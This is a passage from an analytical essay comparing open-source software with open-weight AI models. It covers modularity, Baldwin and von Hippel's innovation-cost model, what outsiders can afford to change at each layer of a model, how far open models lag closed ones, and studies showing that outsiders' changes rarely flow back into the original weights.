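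Osterloh and Rota also worried that software patents would make contributing too risky for volunteers who could not afford lawyers. Linux avoided the worst of this partly because IBM, Red Hat and other companies that had come to depend on it set up a shared patent pool in 2005 to protect it.

### What the change means

In his 2026 essay *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that every wave of computing begins with many people inventing in the open, and that the eventual winner gradually closes its products to keep competitors out. He argues that the licence matters less than whether outsiders can replace or extend one part without asking permission. Unix attracted contributors under a proprietary licence because it consisted of small tools that worked together. OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft's office programs, had an open licence but was built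 as one large block, and few outsiders joined. Netscape and Microsoft crammed features into their web servers, while Apache stayed small and let anyone add modules.

The Unix case is convincing because people contributed to its modular design despite a restrictive licence. But AT&T could still end the sharing, and the students and professors working on Unix had no legal way to continue with its code. O'Reilly also overstates Apache's victory when he writes that its rivals were soon "history", since about 40 per cent of websites were using something else in 2001. Modularity seems to explain why people join a project, and the licence why they can continue it if its owner closes it. In 2023, for example, HashiCorp put its popular program Terraform under a more restrictive licence, and users continued the last open version as OpenTofu.

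O'Reilly thinks the leading AI companies are repeating Netscape's mistake by building more of a model's behaviour into its weights, where outsiders can't edit it. He quotes the software engineer Addy Osmani, who says almost nobody he works with changes weights, but they constantly rewrite the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On this view, open weights alone will not bring back the conditions that helped Apache.

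Free software was meant to give freedom to computer users, but Kelkar argues that it ended up freeing developers. He discusses Kelty's 2013 remark that there is no free software and that the problem it solved is still with us. Neither regards this as a betrayal; Kelkar writes that the world changed around open source. Most people who use Linux today do so through an Android phone or a website, and they can't alter either in the way Stallman wanted users to. Companies, meanwhile, can build on the same code for free. Kelkar warns that supporters of open AI also want different things, and that publishing weights will not determine which of those things they get.

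This criticism is fair about Stallman's aim, but it leaves out that users gained cheaper services and more competition even if they never saw any source code. The July 2026 signatories mostly promise indirect benefits like these. Evidence that open source failed to free users therefore counts against anyone who says open weights will give ordinary people control over AI, but not against the signatories.

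The Linux Foundation treats the growth of paid work as a success. *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*, which it published, describes Torvalds's "passion project" growing into a joint effort by thousands of developers employed by hundreds of companies. One reason the unpaid share fell, according to the 2016 kernel report, is that kernel developers are scarce, so anyone who shows they can do the work soon gets a job offer. If that is right, many of the paid developers are former volunteers whose hobby led to their jobs. The volunteers' share can also fall without any of them leaving. If 100 volunteers make ten changes each and employees make 5,000, the volunteers' share is 17 per cent; if the volunteers make the same number again but employees make 12,000, it drops to 8 per cent.

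The report called its explanation plausible but did not follow individual careers, so it doesn't show how many volunteers companies hired and how many gave up. *Free software production as critical social practice* offers a less cheerful interpretation, in which volunteers organised in opposition to ordinary commercial life and companies then borrowed their values to justify new ways of making a profit.

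Paid work has also spread unevenly. Companies assign developers to Linux, where they need particular features, but for years they left OpenSSL and xz to one or two people each, even though their products relied on both. After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others agreed to fund OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation, but ten years later Collin was still maintaining xz without pay.

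## What an outsider can afford to change in an AI model

Employers pay for most of the work on Linux, but a student with an ordinary computer can still change any part of it and run the result. People who argue for open models assume that these models give outsiders a similar chance. They do, but only for some parts of an AI system. Rewriting a model's instructions costs about a cent, while training a leading model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

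### When innovation is worth the cost

Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, compare three kinds of innovator:

- A *single user* is a person or firm that designs something in order to use it.
- A *producer* designs something in order to sell it, and gets no other benefit from it.
- An *open collaborative project* is a group of people who share the design work and publish the results. They don't compete with each other over the design or plan to sell it.

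They call an innovation *viable* if everyone whose contribution it needs expects to gain more than they spend. For each contributor *i*, this means

Vᵢ > dᵢ + cᵢ + uᵢ + tᵢ

V is what the finished innovation is worth to that contributor. The design cost, d, is the cost of working out what the innovation should do and how. The communication cost, c, is the cost of exchanging information about the design with people in other organisations. The production cost, u, is the cost of turning the design into something usable, and the transaction cost, t, covers securing rights, writing contracts and collecting payment. Baldwin and von Hippel first assume that production and transaction costs are the same for all three kinds of innovator, and subtract both from V. The remainder, v = V − u − t, is the value of the design itself, and the condition becomes vᵢ > dᵢ + cᵢ.

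A single user has nobody outside to inform or persuade, so communication drops out:

dₛ < vₛ

A teacher who would gain $500 from a program that marks spelling tests will write it if the work takes less than $500 worth of time.

A producer needs to expect a profit, Π:

Π = p∗Q∗ − dₚ − cₚ > 0

p∗ and Q∗ are the price and number of sales that earn the most after production and transaction costs. A company that could sell the marking program to 1,000 schools for $40 each could spend up to $40,000 designing and advertising it, eighty times as much as the teacher.

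In an open project, each member can make some part of the design for less than it is worth to them (dₛᵢ < vₛᵢ). They would also like other parts, worth vₒᵢ in total, that would cost them too much to make. Member *i* will share their own part if they expect enough in return:

Σⱼ ρⱼ φⱼ vₒᵢ > cᵢ

The sum is over all the other members, where ρⱼ is the probability that member *j* responds with a contribution and φⱼ is the fraction of the missing parts that *j* can supply. Suppose there are 20 other teachers, each with a 10 per cent chance of supplying 5 per cent of what the first teacher lacks. If the missing parts are worth $500, the expected return is $50. That justifies spending $10 worth of time putting the program online, but not $80 on mailing printed copies.

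The largest design that the group can afford depends on how many members it has:

Σ dₛᵢ < Σ vₛᵢ = N v̄ₛ

A group of N members can produce a design costing up to N v̄ₛ, where v̄ₛ is the average value that each puts on their own part. Two hundred teachers with parts worth $500 each could produce a design costing up to $100,000, which is more than the company could spend. People who join for fun, to learn or to gain a reputation raise the limit further. Such a contributor takes part if the value they get, vₐ, exceeds their costs, dₐ + cₐ, and M of them raise the limit to N v̄ₛ + M(v̄ₐ − c̄ₐ). This works only if the design divides into modules that people can work on separately.

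Baldwin and von Hippel expected cheap computers and the internet to keep lowering the costs of design (d) and communication (c), and so to shift innovation from producers towards users and open projects. That fits open software well, because copying a program costs almost nothing. A model is also cheap to copy, but every answer it gives takes a lot of computing, so the production cost (u) doesn't fall to zero. They also expected users, producers and open projects to combine, each doing what it could do most cheaply. Open-weight models are one such combination, in which a producer pays for pre-training and users pay for whatever they change.

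### What each layer costs

The Altair kit cost $397 in January 1975, or about $2,450 in 2025 money, and the table uses that price as its unit. The table's prices cover computing and equipment but not labor.

| What the outsider does | Price in 2025 or 2026 | In Altairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites a prompt | about 1 cent a try | almost nothing |
| Tests a new harness | about $22 | 1/100 |
| Quantises a model | free, plus up to $2,500 for a card to run it | 0 to 1 |
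| Fine-tunes a model of 32 billion weights | about $20 | 1/100 |
| Trains a very small model from scratch | about $100 | 1/25 |
| Repeats the last training stage of DeepSeek R1 | $294,000 | 120 |
| Pre-trains a large model | $5.6 million to $170 million or more | 2,300 to 69,000 |

A *prompt* is the text that tells a model what to do. Companies charge for models by the *token*, a word or a piece of one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga 2026) lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs about one cent. Changing the harness takes programming and testing. Tests that use five million input tokens and half a million output tokens would cost $22.50 on K3. Running K3 once through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of benchmarks, cost $2,437,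 about the price of an Altair in today's dollars.

Quantisation makes a model small enough for cheaper hardware. Developers usually publish each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. At four bits a weight, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the conversion program divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. With a scale of 0.1, for example, it stores a weight of 0.234 as 2, which the computer later reads as 0.2. These errors are small, and the model usually works almost as well as before. Free programs do the conversion on an ordinary computer. The result fits on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a 32-gigabyte gaming card that sold for under $2,500 when the research group Epoch AI wrote about it in August 2025. Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes even at four bits a weight, which would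 take 44 of those cards, or about $110,000.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, can now cost about $20. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, with colleagues elsewhere, fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took sixteen data-centre chips 26 minutes, or about seven chip-hours, at a rental price of $3 an hour. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's model scored 47 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the fine-tuned version, s1-32B, scored 59.6 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the previous September, scored 60 per cent. The $20 paid for only the last step, since Alibaba had trained the original model and one of Google's models had written the worked solutions.

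People with a single graphics card often use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. Part of a model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves these unchanged and trains two smaller grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original as a correction. The two grids contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as the original.

Training a complete model is also cheap if the model is tiny. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, published nanochat, a program that trains a chatbot from scratch in about four hours on eight rented chips. The chatbot has about 560 million weights and can write simple stories, but it is far weaker than the free models anyone can download. The program is mainly useful for teaching people how training works.

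Pre-training a model that can compete with the leaders costs far more than further training an existing one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent an estimated $5.6 million on the base model for its January 2025 reasoning model, R1, and $294,000 on a later stage that rewarded the model for good answers. Taboga notes that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, and that later analysts doubted DeepSeek's efficiency claims. He also cites Stanford estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's open Llama 3.1.

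Few developers publish the cost of newer models, but estimates of the computing used give a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that a May 2025 version of R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that xAI's Grok 4, released two months later, used 5 × 10²⁶, although it labels the second figure speculative. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, training Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million. GPT-4 had used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. Baldwin and von Hippel expected design costs to fall, but the cost of developing the largest AI models rose steeply.

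### Two layers in the model

Suppose an archivist wants a model to modernise the spelling in eighteenth-century parish records, which would save $1,000 worth of work. Fine-tuning an open model takes $50 of rented computing and twenty hours, which the archivist values at $20 an hour. The single user's condition holds because the cost, dₛ, is $450 and the value, vₛ, is $1,000. If the archivist enjoys the fine-tuning, the hours cost nothing and dₛ is only $50.

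A producer would not make this model. If 40 archivists would each pay $300 for it, p∗Q∗ is $12,000, which would not cover a month of an engineer's time and the work of finding customers. Fine-tuning lets people fill gaps that are too small for companies, and this is the economic model's clearest support for open weights. The archivist doesn't have to count the cost of pre-training because another company has already paid it.

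Pre-training Llama 3.1, by contrast, costs $170 million, far more than the value any person at home would get from using it, so dₛ is far above vₛ. A producer could recover that cost. If two million subscribers each brought in $120 a year after the cost of serving them, p∗Q∗ would be $240 million, enough to pay for the training and $40 million of marketing, with $30 million left over.

An open project would need 3.4 million people to give $50 each to pay for Llama 3.1, but only about 112,000 to pay for a base model at DeepSeek's reported cost. That is fewer than the 140,000 who bought *BYTE* in 1978, so money alone might not rule out a large model built by amateurs.

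Volunteers can't yet pre-train a large model together because the work is hard to divide. In Baldwin and von Hippel's model, each member starts with a part that is worth making for its own sake. Stallman's volunteers could each write a useful program, and the programs together made an operating system. But a hundred-thousandth of a training run is worth nothing to the person who does it. Pre-training also repeatedly adjusts all the weights together, and normally needs thousands of closely connected chips. Some groups have trained smaller models on scattered machines over the internet, which may eventually make the work easier to divide. For now, enthusiasts would have to fund an organisation to run the training for them.

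The model leaves out a fourth possibility, governments, although a government paid for the TX-0 computer. A group of Swiss public research institutions trained an AI model called Apertus on a public supercomputer and published its weights, data and training code.

### Time-sharing again

Karpathy, in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, compared the state of AI to computing in the 1960s. He gave the talk on 17 June 2025 at the startup investor Y Combinator, according to *What's Software 3.0?* (2025). He argued that large models are expensive to run, so companies keep them in central data centres and users connect over a network. Each machine works on many people's requests at once, because one person would not keep it busy. This is time-sharing, and he concluded that the personal computing revolution in AI "hasn't happened yet". He saw an early sign of it in people running models on Apple's Mac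 mini. The speed of answering one person at a time depends mostly on how quickly a machine can read the model's weights from memory, which the Mac mini does well.

Karpathy also pointed out that governments and large companies usually get a new technology first, as they did with computers, but language models reached billions of people almost at once. Many of those people used them for everyday questions, such as how to boil an egg.

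The prices still support Karpathy's reasoning for most users. The $2,500 that buys a gaming card would also buy about 167 million tokens of output from Kimi K3, or roughly 125 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four years of full-time work. Renting is cheaper except for people who leave a model running unattended. Others may still want their own machine for privacy, or so that nobody can withdraw the model they depend on.

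Home models are much better than the comparison with the 1960s might suggest. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming card matched what the leading models could do six to twelve months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, for instance, with 32 billion weights, scored 51 that July on the then-current Artificial Analysis index, one point less than OpenAI's o1 of December 2024. Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

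Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) measures how much ability people lose by using smaller hardware. The best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI, scored 23 points below. That is a large loss, given that Kimi K3 scored 57 at its release. These models can still do useful work, and in November Willison (2026) wrote about running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. Home AI is already more useful than a newly bought Altair, which could do almost nothing when its owner first switched it on. The remaining obstacle is that rented models are both better and cheap.

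### How far open models trail closed ones

People who can pay for a server or rent an open model can use models much closer to the leading ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. Epoch's later figure, for January to May 2026, was four months. Mozilla calculated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

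*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the most recent estimate. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures exclude models that companies use privately and haven't released.

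The gap is wider in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in tests of computer security skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what users would notice. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points in a test of professional work, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time.

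These gaps are small by historical standards, and they matter more to a company choosing a coding tool than to someone adapting a model as a hobby. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### Where people actually tinker

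Fine-tuning may be cheap, but the developers whom Addy Osmani described to O'Reilly rarely do it and rework the harness instead. Osmani listed the parts that they change:

- *skills*, written instructions for a kind of task, which the model reads when it needs them
- *subagents*, further copies of a model that take on part of a job
- *hooks*, small programs that run automatically at set moments
- *context files*, notes about a project that the model always sees

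Most of these are text files, and anyone who can write clear instructions can change them. Osmani is reporting on professional developers he knows, so his remark is weak evidence about hobbyists who fine-tune image generators or small language models. It does fit the prices, because changing a harness needs no special hardware and the results are visible in minutes.

If Osmani is right, the argument for open weights is somewhat weaker, because outsiders can change the cheapest layers without access to the weights. Many developers already write skills and hooks around closed models.

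Open weights help in less direct ways. O'Reilly quotes Drew Breunig, who began using the Chinese models GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better inside a harness he wrote himself, not to save money. Someone who downloads a model can also keep the version their harness was built for, whereas the owner of a closed model can replace it at any time.

### Whether coding agents lower the threshold

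A coding agent is a model in a harness that writes, runs and corrects programs by itself. Davis (2026), in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, suggests that plumbers, café owners and home-care cooperatives could now make their own software by describing what they want. In Baldwin and von Hippel's terms, agents reduce d, the cost of design. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours at $50 an hour to build a harness, which costs $2,000. If an agent cuts the work to four hours and uses $40 of tokens, the cost falls to $240, and a person who values the harness at $500 can now justify making it. Mozilla found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 also fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

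Agents can therefore make the cheap layers much easier for an outsider to change, including by doing the data preparation and programming that fine-tuning needs. They help much less with pre-training, where most of the cost is computing. An agent might find a more efficient way to train, but the large developers also have agents, and far more chips to test the results.

People join an open project to get the parts they can't make for themselves, which are worth vₒ in the model. The more an agent can do for each of them, the smaller vₒ becomes and the less reason anyone has to share, a side effect that supporters of open models may not welcome. O'Reilly gives the example of Pi, an open source harness written by Mario Zechner, which users leave by typing "/quit". Many of them wanted "/exit", as in other tools, and sent in requests or finished code for it. Zechner refuses them all and says they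 should ask Pi to add the command to their own copy. By contrast, the webmasters who built Apache in 1995 pooled their corrections because each would otherwise have had to make them all alone.

Davis adds that people need a tool like Anthropic's Claude Code to do this, and that Anthropic has close ties with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. By the time he wrote, open models could do part of this work. In July, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of tasks in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. An outsider can use an open model to make further changes cheap, but somebody still has to provide that model.

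### Who gives away the expensive layer

Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, publishes how much people use each one. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers, so its figures don't measure all AI use.

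The hobbyists of 1975 also depended on large companies, since they couldn't make their own microprocessors. But Intel earned money on every chip that went into an Altair, so it had a reason to keep supplying them. A company that lets people download its model's weights earns nothing from the download. According to Mozilla's first report on the subject, open models handled about a third of AI use and received 4 per cent of the revenue.

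Companies that release weights must therefore expect to gain in some other way. Taboga argues that a free model moves profits elsewhere instead of destroying them, as free software did in the 1990s. Customers still pay for computing, support and products that use the model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi publish open models and also sell cloud services, apps or phones. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Kimi K3 came out, Alibaba and Tencent shares fell by about 1 per cent and Xiaomi's rose. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which depend much more on their models, fell by 35 and 17 per cent. Other news also affected prices, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that large firms with other businesses can afford to give models away for longer than specialists can.

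A company may also release a model to hurt its competitors. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, a British start-up, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing models as powerful, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison published the passage in July 2026.

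Baldwin and von Hippel's condition for producers explains how this would work. Suppose that a start-up needs $6 million to design and market a model and expects p∗Q∗, the price times the quantity sold, to be $10 million. If a free model of the same quality forces the start-up to lower its price and this total falls to $4 million, investors will not fund the start-up. Outsiders get a free model but have fewer suppliers later. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025. The email is therefore evidence of what its chief executive was thinking, not of what the company did, and it is not evidence of why Moonshot or Alibaba publish their weights.

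Motives like these can change when a company's position does. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla counts as the first such increase for an open model. Because the weights were already public, other companies could still offer the same model at close to the cost of computing, as Taboga explains. This protects outsiders from higher prices for models they already have, but companies can still decide not to release later ones.

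A model that nobody replaces falls further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leaders when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, or if the US government barred Americans from using them, American outsiders would have to fall back on Ergo, which is 84 days further behind.

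## Whether improvements flow back into open models

Outsiders would depend less on a company's next release if their own improvements went into it. Linux maintainers merge outsiders' fixes into the next version, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter expect a broad community to improve open models too. But people who change a model almost always make a *variant*, a separate copy under a new name, leaving the original model unchanged.

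Suppose a program and a model each have a hundred faults, and a hundred people each fix a different one. If the program's maintainers accept all the fixes, every user gets a program without those faults. Fixing the model produces a hundred variants, each with ninety-nine faults left, and a user has to choose one.

### Why a fine-tuned model doesn't merge

A correction to a program may change three lines of text. A maintainer can read them, work out what they do and copy them into the latest version, even if other people have changed other files in the meantime. Fine-tuning can shift every weight in a model slightly, and nobody can tell what a weight contributes by looking at it.

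For example, a weight in the original model might be 0.50. A doctor fine-tunes a copy on medical notes, and the weight becomes 0.58. A lawyer fine-tunes another copy on contracts, and it becomes 0.44. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.52, a value that neither person's training produced. When this is done across billions of weights, the combined model may have both skills, one or neither, and the only way to find out is to test it.

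Developers do merge models, and it sometimes works, but it hasn't become a common way to build on other people's changes. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, merged models fell from 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

Low-rank adaptation solves part of the problem because it can keep an outsider's changes in a small separate file, which anyone with the same original model can add or leave out. But the file fits only the weights that its author started from. When the developer pre-trains a successor, the new model has entirely different weights, so the author has to fine-tune again.

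To carry an outsider's improvement into a newly trained model, the developer has to add it to the training data or training code that produce the weights. The outsider might send new examples, or a change to the program that filters the data. The developer would then have to run the training to see whether it helped. Outsiders can propose such changes much more easily if they can see the existing data and code.

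### What most releases leave out

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, has tried to specify what a developer should publish. Its software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody could say clearly what that form was for an AI system when the group began work on a new definition.

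The AI definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer has to supply three things that make this possible:

- the *parameters*, which include the weights
- the *code*, meaning all the source code for training and running the system, including any that processed or filtered the data
- *data information*, with enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system

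The definition requires developers to describe all of their training data, including any they can't share, and to list where people can get the parts that are public or for sale. It doesn't require them to release the data. Mozilla supported this compromise because full datasets are hard to share and a stricter rule would have excluded much otherwise open work. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute that the definition has not settled. Some people regard training data as the equivalent of source code because the weights derive from it, while others raise concerns about privacy, licences and consent.

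Few developers meet even the compromise. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the data recipe that the AI definition asks for. (Mozilla lists ten criteria beside this result, but they come from the older software definition, which doesn't cover data.) Mozilla's sample evidently left out fully open models such as Olmo and Apertus. DeepSeek's R1 is more typical. DeepSeek published the model's weights and described its training methods, but didn't release its training data.

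The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that five of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence. Such a licence lets anyone change the model, but a person who wants to retrain it still lacks the materials.

Developers used to disclose more of their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with public training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8 per cent in 2025. They counted only the fine-tuning data for fine-tuned models, so even the 2025 figure probably overstates how much pre-training data outsiders can see.

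Many people who use open models don't mind that the training data and code are missing. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own machines. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford to retrain the model, and valued the weights much more. The weights probably are the preferred form for modification for someone making a variant, but the data and code matter to people who want to improve the next model.

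### Comparing models with software

*From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) is the most direct test of whether outsiders improve open models as they improve open software. Ye and Zhou collected 1,440,527 model repositories from Hugging Face. A repository holds a project's files and a record of every change. They also sampled 1,428,792 software repositories from GitHub, the main website for open source code, all created since 2016, the year Hugging Face began. They removed the automated accounts they could identify, then compared three kinds of activity.

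| Activity per repository | Software, average | Models, average | Software, median | Models, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | 1,464 | 10.7 | 24 | 2 |
| Issues or discussions | 35.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stars or likes | 143 | 0.9 | 16 | 0 |

Ye and Zhou emphasise that all three averages are more than 100 times higher for software, but a few very large projects raise the software averages. One GitHub repository had 71.9 million commits, which accounts for 50 of the average of 1,464. Medians better describe an ordinary project. The median software repository has twelve times as many commits as the median model, and neither has any discussion.

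The difference remains among popular projects. Ye and Zhou took the 10,000 software repositories with the most stars and the 10,000 model repositories with the most likes, and linked any two developers who had committed to the same one. Software developers had an average of 422 links, and model developers had seven.

They also found that, in model repositories owned by organisations, 79.55 per cent of the people who committed changes were members of the publishing organisation and 19.36 per cent worked for Hugging Face. About one in ninety came from anywhere else. Outsiders did join the discussions, where only 9 per cent of participants belonged to the publisher.

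Ye and Zhou could not make the same count for software because GitHub hides most membership lists. They instead cite a 2018 study in which outsiders made 56.7 per cent of the commits to company-owned projects. That figure counts commits while theirs counts people, but the gap between 1 per cent and 57 per cent is too large for the difference in method to matter much.

Messages about software and models also differed in topic. Ye and Zhou sorted them with a language model and checked the results by labelling 100 messages by hand. In software, 42.7 per cent of messages reported bugs and 28.2 per cent suggested improvements. For models, the largest groups were questions about use, at 40 per cent, and reports of how well the model performed, at 22.3 per cent. One person, for instance, reported that a Llama model did better with a plain prompt than with one in its chat format, which helps other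 users but doesn't change the model's weights.

Ye and Zhou left out *pull requests*, GitHub users' formal requests to merge their changes into a project, because people rarely use the equivalent on Hugging Face. The study may therefore understate the difference in the activity that matters most here. Developers usually keep the programs for training and running models on GitHub, and those programs would count as software in this comparison, so the results are more about the difference between code and weights than about the habits of people who work on AI.

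### Why contributors stay outside

Ye and Zhou then interviewed ten people who had worked on both open software and open models, and asked for their explanations. Several gave reasons related to the weights themselves. Nobody can trace the effects of changing weights the way they can with code. One researcher said that a project can't assign a model's layers to independent groups, as it could with modules of a program. Training also involves random choices and depends on details of the hardware and software, so repeating a run produces a somewhat different model, which makes it hard to confirm an improvement.

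Cost and secrecy also keep outsiders away. An interviewee from a technology company said the company had invested over $500 million in the previous year, 70 per cent of it in computing. Companies treat their best training data as an asset, and even those that pay outsiders to collect data keep the later stages of the work to themselves.

The available tools don't help much. Version control software shows programmers exactly which lines differ between two versions, but it can't show anything comparable for a large file of weights. One interviewee described experiments with storing only the pieces of a file that have changed. That would save space and keep a history, but it wouldn't explain what a change does.

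Credit is also harder to assign for a model than for software, where people can at least count the lines each person wrote. A model's quality comes from computing, data and methods together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The experimenters who shared their work on flight before 1903 hoped for credit from other enthusiasts, but someone who supplies a few thousand good examples to a training run can expect much less.

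The interviewers showed participants the statistics before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged them to agree with the findings. Still, the technical reasons participants gave would apply even if every company wanted outside help. Better tools or more generous companies could address the secrecy and part of the credit problem, but not the cost of training or the unreadable weights.

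### Why outsiders' models are popular anyway

Longpre and colleagues describe a shift in development towards independent users, but their figures are shares of downloads, not of developers or contributions. They examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Models from individual accounts with no organisation behind them received 16.5 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 38.7 per cent in 2025, while the share for companies' models fell from 69.2 to 37 per cent.

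The two studies can both be right because they count different things.

| | Ye and Zhou | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | People who changed the files in a model's repository | Downloads of models |
| Whose models | Those of organisations | Those of companies, universities, communities and individuals |
| Main result | 98.91% of contributors worked for the publisher or Hugging Face | The share going to unaffiliated accounts rose from 17% to 39% |
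| What the result leaves open | How many variants outsiders made in their own repositories | Whether any variant improved the model it came from |

Suppose a company publishes a model and five employees make every change to its repository. Forty outsiders fine-tune copies and upload them to their own accounts. People download the company's model 600,000 times and the copies 400,000 times. By Ye and Zhou's measure, the company's model has no outside contributors, though by the other measure outsiders account for 40 per cent of the downloads. People want the outsiders' versions, but none of that work has gone back into the company's model.

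The rise to 39 per cent doesn't show how many individuals were involved either. One account, Bingsu, received 5.3 per cent of all downloads in the ranking for the whole period, more than Facebook's 4.6 per cent. An account without an organisation can also belong to a professional.

Three communities that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats, including quantised ones, received over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues therefore recalculated the shares, crediting each download to the developer of the original model. Developers outside the top twenty still went from 20 per cent of downloads to more than half. Power over open models spread out, at least until 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen began to concentrate it again.

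### How a forum builds on unfinished work

Lee and colleagues' study of r/LocalLLaMA follows what happens to an outsider's work after publication, which neither set of statistics measures. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. A program grouped the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 that concerned openness, adoption or development. They then read the most discussed threads, and one researcher labelled the themes while the others questioned the interpretations. They give two sizes for the final sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, so it is unclear how much material they read closely.

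They found a recurring cycle. Someone publishes a *partial contribution*, which is useful but incomplete, such as a dataset that nobody has yet trained a model on, or a quantised model that nobody has tested for lost quality. Other members point out what is missing, suggest fixes and thank the author. Then somebody extends the work, and the result may also be incomplete and start another round.

WizardVicunaLM is their clearest example. One member published this fine-tuned model along with a new training method, but lacked the computing power to try the method on larger models. After commenters asked for other sizes, several members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in quantised formats for people with smaller machines.

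Volunteers shared and reused the training method, which people can read and repeat. Hobby computer clubs were known for this kind of cooperation. But the volunteers' fine-tuning produced separate models and did not improve the original weights they started from.

Other projects on the forum produced things that people could keep using with later models. Members pooled their tests of quantised models at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, so nobody had to run them all. After software updates repeatedly broke older model files, members supported GGUF, a file format intended to stay stable. One member started KoboldCpp, a more stable version of llama.cpp, which people use to run models at home. A discussion about testing systems that look up documents before answering led another member to write AutoRAG, a toolkit for building and comparing such systems.

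Interest from other members also led the makers of a voice assistant and of PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, to publish their source code.

Lee and colleagues studied the posts with the most comments, so they saw very little of what happens to contributions that nobody answers. The cycle clearly can work, but their study doesn't show how often it does. They also found that members spend much of their effort on fixes that a model's developer could have made unnecessary, such as getting a new model to run in the usual programs. They argue that developers should do this work before release so that volunteers can spend their time on new ideas.

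### Where sharing adds up

People who train models for a living, or in large volunteer projects, also cooperate mostly on work surrounding the weights rather than on the weights themselves. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, including ones from Meta, the EleutherAI research community and AI Singapore. They looked for projects with signs of collaboration, so the interviews probably show more collaboration than is usual.

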